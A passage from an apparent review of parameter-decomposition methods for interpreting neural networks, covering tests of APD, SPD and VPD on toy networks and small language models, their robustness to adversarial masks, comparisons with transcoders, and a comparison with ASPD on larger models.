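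The side effect comes from the fixed random matrix, $W_E$. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but not exactly, so the residual connection delivers $W_E^\top W_E x$ instead of $x$. The neurons have to make up the difference as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E,$$

where $M$ mixes a little of each input into the outputs for the others.

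This extra job explains the low error. Ignoring a ReLU function gives an average squared error of $1/6$, so computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 gives about 0.083 per function. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network without $M$ on sparse inputs, its error was no lower than this. Making $M$ larger reduced the error, up to a point. When they took a network trained with $M$ and continued training it without $M$, the error went back up as soon as training resumed. They did not fully work out how the network uses $M$, but they found that its neurons concentrate on the roughly 50 directions in which $M$ is strongest.

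Despite this finding, APD and SPD may both describe correctly which weights matter for which input. But the researchers had picked this network as an example of 100 functions sharing 50 neurons, and it does not seem to be one. The author who defended SPD's answer on $W_{\text{out}}$ agreed that the network was a worse testbed than the team had hoped. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed it again and found the same 100 input mechanisms, which shows that the result is repeatable but does not remove the doubt about whether the network's functions share neurons as intended.

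*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides a better testbed. It removes the residual connection and trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Doubling an error then multiplies its contribution to the loss by 16 instead of four, so ignoring half the functions is no longer a good way to reduce the loss. The trained network handles all 100 functions about equally well. It represents each input by a pattern of five to seven active neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ roughly reverses this encoding. Given these patterns, a description with only three adjustable numbers comes within about 13% of the network's error. As of July 2026, the paper left running APD and SPD on this network to future work. Anyone doing so would still have to decide whether a matrix that reverses 100 patterns at once is one mechanism or 100.

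### Mechanisms spread over several layers

Parameter components can span layers, so Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons between two layers of 25. APD again found components for single functions, now using neurons in both layers, but more components than before covered two functions.

SPD worked on this network and on a three-layer one with 51 neurons and 102 functions, where APD did poorly. In both, the subcomponents of the input matrices matched single functions, and those of the output matrices were active together across all the layers. Bushnaq and colleagues reported that the results varied with the random starting point, and that in the two-layer network the neurons' contributions were slightly too large for reasons they did not understand. Bhagat and colleagues examined only the one-layer design, but the deeper networks use the same kind of random matrix and residual connection,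 so the same doubt applies to them.

The mechanisms of a hand-coded network are known with certainty. Braun and colleagues wrote one that approximates four wavy functions of a number $x$, using a separate set of 10 neurons, scattered over two layers, for each function. Four on-off inputs determine which functions the network adds to its output. The right decomposition has four components, one for each function.

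APD came close to recovering the known mechanisms, but some components contained weights that the original network lacked, and some output weights ended up in the wrong component. Braun and colleagues said they cherry-picked this result from many runs, and small changes to the settings led to very different outcomes. They suggested that APD may have trouble with this network because it was never trained. This was APD's least reliable result, even though this network's mechanisms were the most certain. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test SPD on this network.

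### A toy transformer

None of these networks has the attention heads of a language model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a small transformer with two attention layers, each with one head. Its input is a sequence of random tokens in which a special token $s$ appears somewhere in the middle and again at the end. The network has to predict the token $m$ that followed the first $s$.

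With this architecture, the task requires an induction head, a well-known two-step mechanism. In the first layer, $m$ attends to the previous token and records that it was an $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to $m$ and copies its identity. In each layer, the query and key matrices together determine which position attends to which, and the value matrix determines what information moves between them.

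Christensen and Smith had to make SPD consider the whole sequence when predicting causal importance, because the same token can matter at one position and not at another. The modified method found a single subcomponent in each of five of the six matrices, active mostly at the positions where it is needed in the two-step account. The sixth, the value matrix of the second layer, had 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at $m$. Christensen and Smith believe that this matrix needs more than one direction to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

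They also checked part of the mechanism directly. The first key matrix seemed to match each token to the position after it, so they removed the position information from $m$ before applying the query matrix. The attention from $m$ to the first $s$ fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as this account predicts.

The evidence is weaker for the first layer as a whole. The decomposed network reproduced the original's output almost exactly, but its first-layer attention diverged from the original's by 0.385 on a standard measure, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Evidently, a decomposition can reproduce a network's output even when part of its computation differs. Christensen and Smith acknowledged that the true mechanisms are difficult to establish even in a toy transformer, and that their evidence came largely from ablations.

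### How far the tests reach

Small networks are most informative when a method fails on them, because little besides the method could explain the failure. APD's trouble with the identity matrix was a good reason to replace APD. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for another kind of failure by training a network with two attention layers to copy a number from one position to another. They randomly switched off one of the layers during training, so that each learned to do the copying alone. Their decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents.

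This follows from the method's criteria. If either layer is enough, then one can be on, off or anywhere in between without changing the output, as long as the other stays intact. That layer therefore counts as inactive under the strict test, and leaving it out makes the decomposition more minimal. Anyone who used such a decomposition to delete a fact from a network could remove one copy and leave another. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that the standard methods have not dealt with this problem either.

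Finding the columns of $W$ shows that SPD can recover mechanisms in superposition when they are sparse, add together and have low rank. The designers chose networks whose mechanisms they expected to have these properties, which they can't do with a language model. If a language model's computation doesn't divide into sparse parts that add up in parameter space, SPD could pass all these tests and still give a misleading account of that computation.

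## Evidence from language models, where the mechanisms are unknown

Nobody knows which mechanisms a language model has learned, so researchers can't check a decomposition against the right answer and have to rely on indirect tests. On each input, the few subcomponents that matter should reproduce the model's output, and ablating the rest should leave that output intact. Examples should make it clear what a subcomponent does, and editing it should change the model's behaviour as expected. No single test is enough, since the lookup table described earlier, with one component for each training input, would reproduce the output perfectly while using very few components at a time.

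Christensen and Smith, who tested SPD on a toy transformer, also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no work using SPD had measured the effect of ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. When they trained decompositions with random masks alone, such ablations made the output worse than random guessing, a problem they designed VPD to fix.

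### What VPD adds to SPD

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and random masks, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, but it also searches for the values of $r$ that most increase the output error. It does this by gradient ascent, computing how the error would change if each value moved slightly, then moving all the values in the direction that raises the error while keeping them between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce the error. A full search on every batch would take too much compute, so VPD carries the values over from batch to batch and takes three more ascent steps each time.

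VPD also penalises subcomponents for being active often. If every importance is 0 or 1, a subcomponent active at $n$ positions in a batch adds $n\log_2(1+n)$ to this penalty. One active at 1,000 positions adds about 9,970, while two active at 500 positions each add a total of about 8,970. This favours separating unrelated mechanisms that happen to share a rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula mainly by trial and error, but they also justify it by description length, arguing that errors in a frequently used subcomponent do harm more often, so it takes more bits to store accurately enough. The penalty gives VPD an incentive to split subcomponents, which SPD lacked, so the ablation tests are the main safeguard against feature splitting.

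For each weight matrix, VPD adds a remainder equal to the matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents, so the subcomponents and remainder always add up exactly to the matrix. In the earlier counterexample, a remainder like this let a set of unrelated expert networks pass as a decomposition. VPD prevents this by fixing the remainder's causal importance at zero, so the output must stay the same however much of the remainder the masks remove. Another penalty keeps the remainder small.

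VPD also predicts the importances with a much larger network than SPD does, an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with it. This size makes the earlier worry that the masks could do the computing more serious, so it matters a great deal whether the decomposition withstands damaging masks.

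### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their four-layer model on the Pile, a large collection of text, and split 24 of the model's weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. About 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2%, were active at each position in a text. This is an average of eight or nine per matrix, where the matrices have rank up to 768.

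The table shows how well different versions of the decomposed model predict the next token, with the remainder left out. Lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
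| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. VPD does about as well while replacing nearly the whole model, but GPT-4 is much larger, so the comparison is rough.

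Random masks leave an unimportant subcomponent at half strength on average, and this gives a lower loss than removing all the unimportant ones, so together they may still do something useful. Another reason for the gap is that VPD never trains on the case where only the important subcomponents remain. Bushnaq and colleagues left this case out on purpose. They say including it would make nearly perfect scores easy to get, but such scores would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

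### Masks chosen to do damage

To test robustness, Bushnaq and colleagues searched from scratch for damaging masks and measured the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, and would be below 11 for a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary.

| Steps of gradient ascent | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
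|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the original | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still makes some sense. By 160 steps, its predictions are confidently wrong, even though the masks can only weaken subcomponents that VPD marked as less than fully important.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an attack can change the output even if the decomposition is right, because of the noise from unused mechanisms discussed earlier. If 10,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.001, their total is typically around 0.1, but removing all the negative ones leaves about 5. The test therefore uses the same masks for all 128 passages in a batch. The noise differs between passages, so an attack can't easily exploit it with shared masks, whereas a flaw in the decomposition should affect many passages at once.

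That precaution makes the collapse at 160 steps harder to attribute to noise. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much better is possible, though they have not settled how much robustness is enough. By their practical standard, removing the subcomponents for biology, for example, should leave the model unchanged on other subjects. Such an edit would not involve searching hundreds of steps for the worst possible mask, so the present decomposition may be good enough for some edits. But it does not show that the subcomponents marked unimportant play no part in the output.

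The model itself may also not be sparse enough. If a transformer uses many mechanisms a little at every position, no small set of subcomponents will reproduce its output well, and VPD will run into its acknowledged difficulty with circuits that are always in use. The figure of 205 active subcomponents suggests sparsity only to the extent that those subcomponents account for what the model does, and on their own they perform about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importances with an adjustable cut-off, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account or a long, accurate one.

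### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model. Some replaced one layer each, while others were cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent can write to several layers. The researchers then replaced all four layers of neurons at once and measured how much the loss rose. Under standard training, the loss rose less for VPD than for the transcoders at the same number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or active parameters.

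However, standard transcoders are trained to match activations one layer at a time, while VPD is trained to match the model's final output, which is closer to what the test measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The result depended on whether the transcoders received the original model's activations or activations already altered by the replacements in earlier layers. The table gives the increase in loss for transcoders that replace one layer each, and for VPD.

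| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders do well under the conditions they were trained in and badly under others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that those trained on altered activations learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the model. VPD is more stable, partly because its subcomponents are pieces of the original weights. But VPD is also trained with many kinds of partial ablation, including ones that resemble both test conditions, so transcoders trained on a mixture of those two conditions would be a fairer comparison.

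Bushnaq and colleagues compared readability using intruder detection. A language model is given several texts on which a latent or subcomponent is active, plus one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents were no more readable than the latents of standard transcoders, the method VPD might replace, and roughly matched their scores only after the researchers discarded activity with a causal importance below 0.1. This filter is reasonable, since rounding those importances down to zero raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

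The evidence on feature splitting favours VPD more clearly. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The researchers also found that 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because VPD's subcomponents have few close matches between runs in any case.

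When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The subcomponents' reading and writing directions, compared separately, scored about 0.5. Latents from standard transcoders scored 0.81, those from standard cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61, and those from transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a language model may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a single subcomponent is weaker evidence of a distinct mechanism than it was in the toy models.

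### How the model predicts "her"

The model predicts "her" as the next word after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances for this one prediction, removing every subcomponent they could. They did this once without random or damaging masks, which left a circuit of six subcomponents, and once with both, which left a circuit of 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for each circuit.

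| Masks used in the test | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Causal importances used as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by four steps of gradient ascent | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. Four of its subcomponents detect that "princess" is female and carry this information through the last attention layer to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first pathway's final subcomponent from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his", which is good causal evidence for that pathway. The circuit also works for "The lady lost".

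But the six subcomponents are far from a full explanation. They give "her" a higher probability than the original model does, because the circuit lacks the parts that favour other words. Damaging masks can bring back enough of those parts to overwhelm the prediction. Random masks do not reveal the problem. A circuit found using random masks had 14 subcomponents, but damaging masks still reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because the usual methods for finding circuits don't use damaging masks.

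The larger circuit is more faithful, though it still loses some of the prediction under attack. It is also much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all of it. A similar analysis of "The prince lost" gave 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit at the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six main subcomponents for the prince, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it treats male pronouns as the default.

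### Attention across several heads

Subcomponents can also describe attention without treating each head as a unit. Let $x_t$ be the activation at the position that is attending and $x_s$ the activation at the position it attends to. The score that head $h$ gives this pair is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$Z^h_{ts} = \sum_{c,c'} (\vec{V}_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,\big(\vec{U}^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_{t-s}\,\vec{U}^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(\vec{V}_{K,c'}\cdot x_s),$$

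where $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The reading directions $\vec{V}$ are the same for every head, so one pair of subcomponents can affect several heads at once.

In the second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. The pair contributes most to the attention score at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents had almost no effect. This supports the claim that heads are not always the right units of analysis. However, the two subcomponents are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so this part of the computation is not sparse.

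### Editing an emoticon

To test editing, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons but not on the same character in other contexts. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that makes "o" more likely.

The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA to make the same change. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both. They used the subcomponent to select the LoRA's training examples, so the decomposition helped both methods. They call the task cherry-picked, because the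 model has a few subcomponents that deal almost exclusively with emoticons. The experiment shows that a subcomponent's interpretation can guide an edit, but not that this is the best way to make one.

### Targeted decomposition and larger models

The targeted variant that Vigouroux and Sharkey tried on toy networks also reduces the computation needed to decompose language models. It adds a high-rank catch-all component for all data except the chosen inputs, so the other components need to account only for those inputs. From a four-layer transformer, they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation used for that model's published decomposition. In a 12-layer transformer, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs. These edits are more practical than the emoticon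 example, but the method leaves most of the model inside the catch-all component.

VPD did badly in an outside test on larger models. Cao and colleagues compared it with their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), on one weight matrix from each of three models. ASPD learns a set of activation latents and pairs each latent with a rank-one piece of the matrix that is on only when the latent is active. It learns to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final output. The table gives intruder-detection scores, where guessing would score 0.20.

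| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models, and filtering out weak importances did not help much. It also did poorly at editing. On Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues removed the components most closely linked to a chosen activation feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. With VPD, it was no more concentrated than when they removed random components.

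Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's poor results to its reliance on the final output, which in a deep model is many layers away from the matrix being decomposed. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD raised its scores, but only to 0.25 and 0.24 on the larger models. Poor tuning is another possible explanation. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD baseline themselves, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that several settings need extensive adjustment for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues also advise against providing more than about twice as many subcomponents as a model needs. Cao and colleagues provided 36,864 for a single matrix in each of the larger models, nearly as many as the original study used for its entire model.

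ASPD's better scores also don't mean it is more faithful. Its training does not require the components to add up to the original weights or the output to survive partial ablations. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because they had mixed or negative effects on the measures tested.

Cao and colleagues also compared ASPD with a circuit that other researchers had traced in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Without training on any information about the circuit, ASPD found components that match the circuit's main steps, including one that responds to repeated names. Removing a matching pair of query and key components from the weights greatly weakened the attention that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Other components were too broad. For example, one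 responds to any token that follows a name, but the circuit needs to pick out the token that follows "John".
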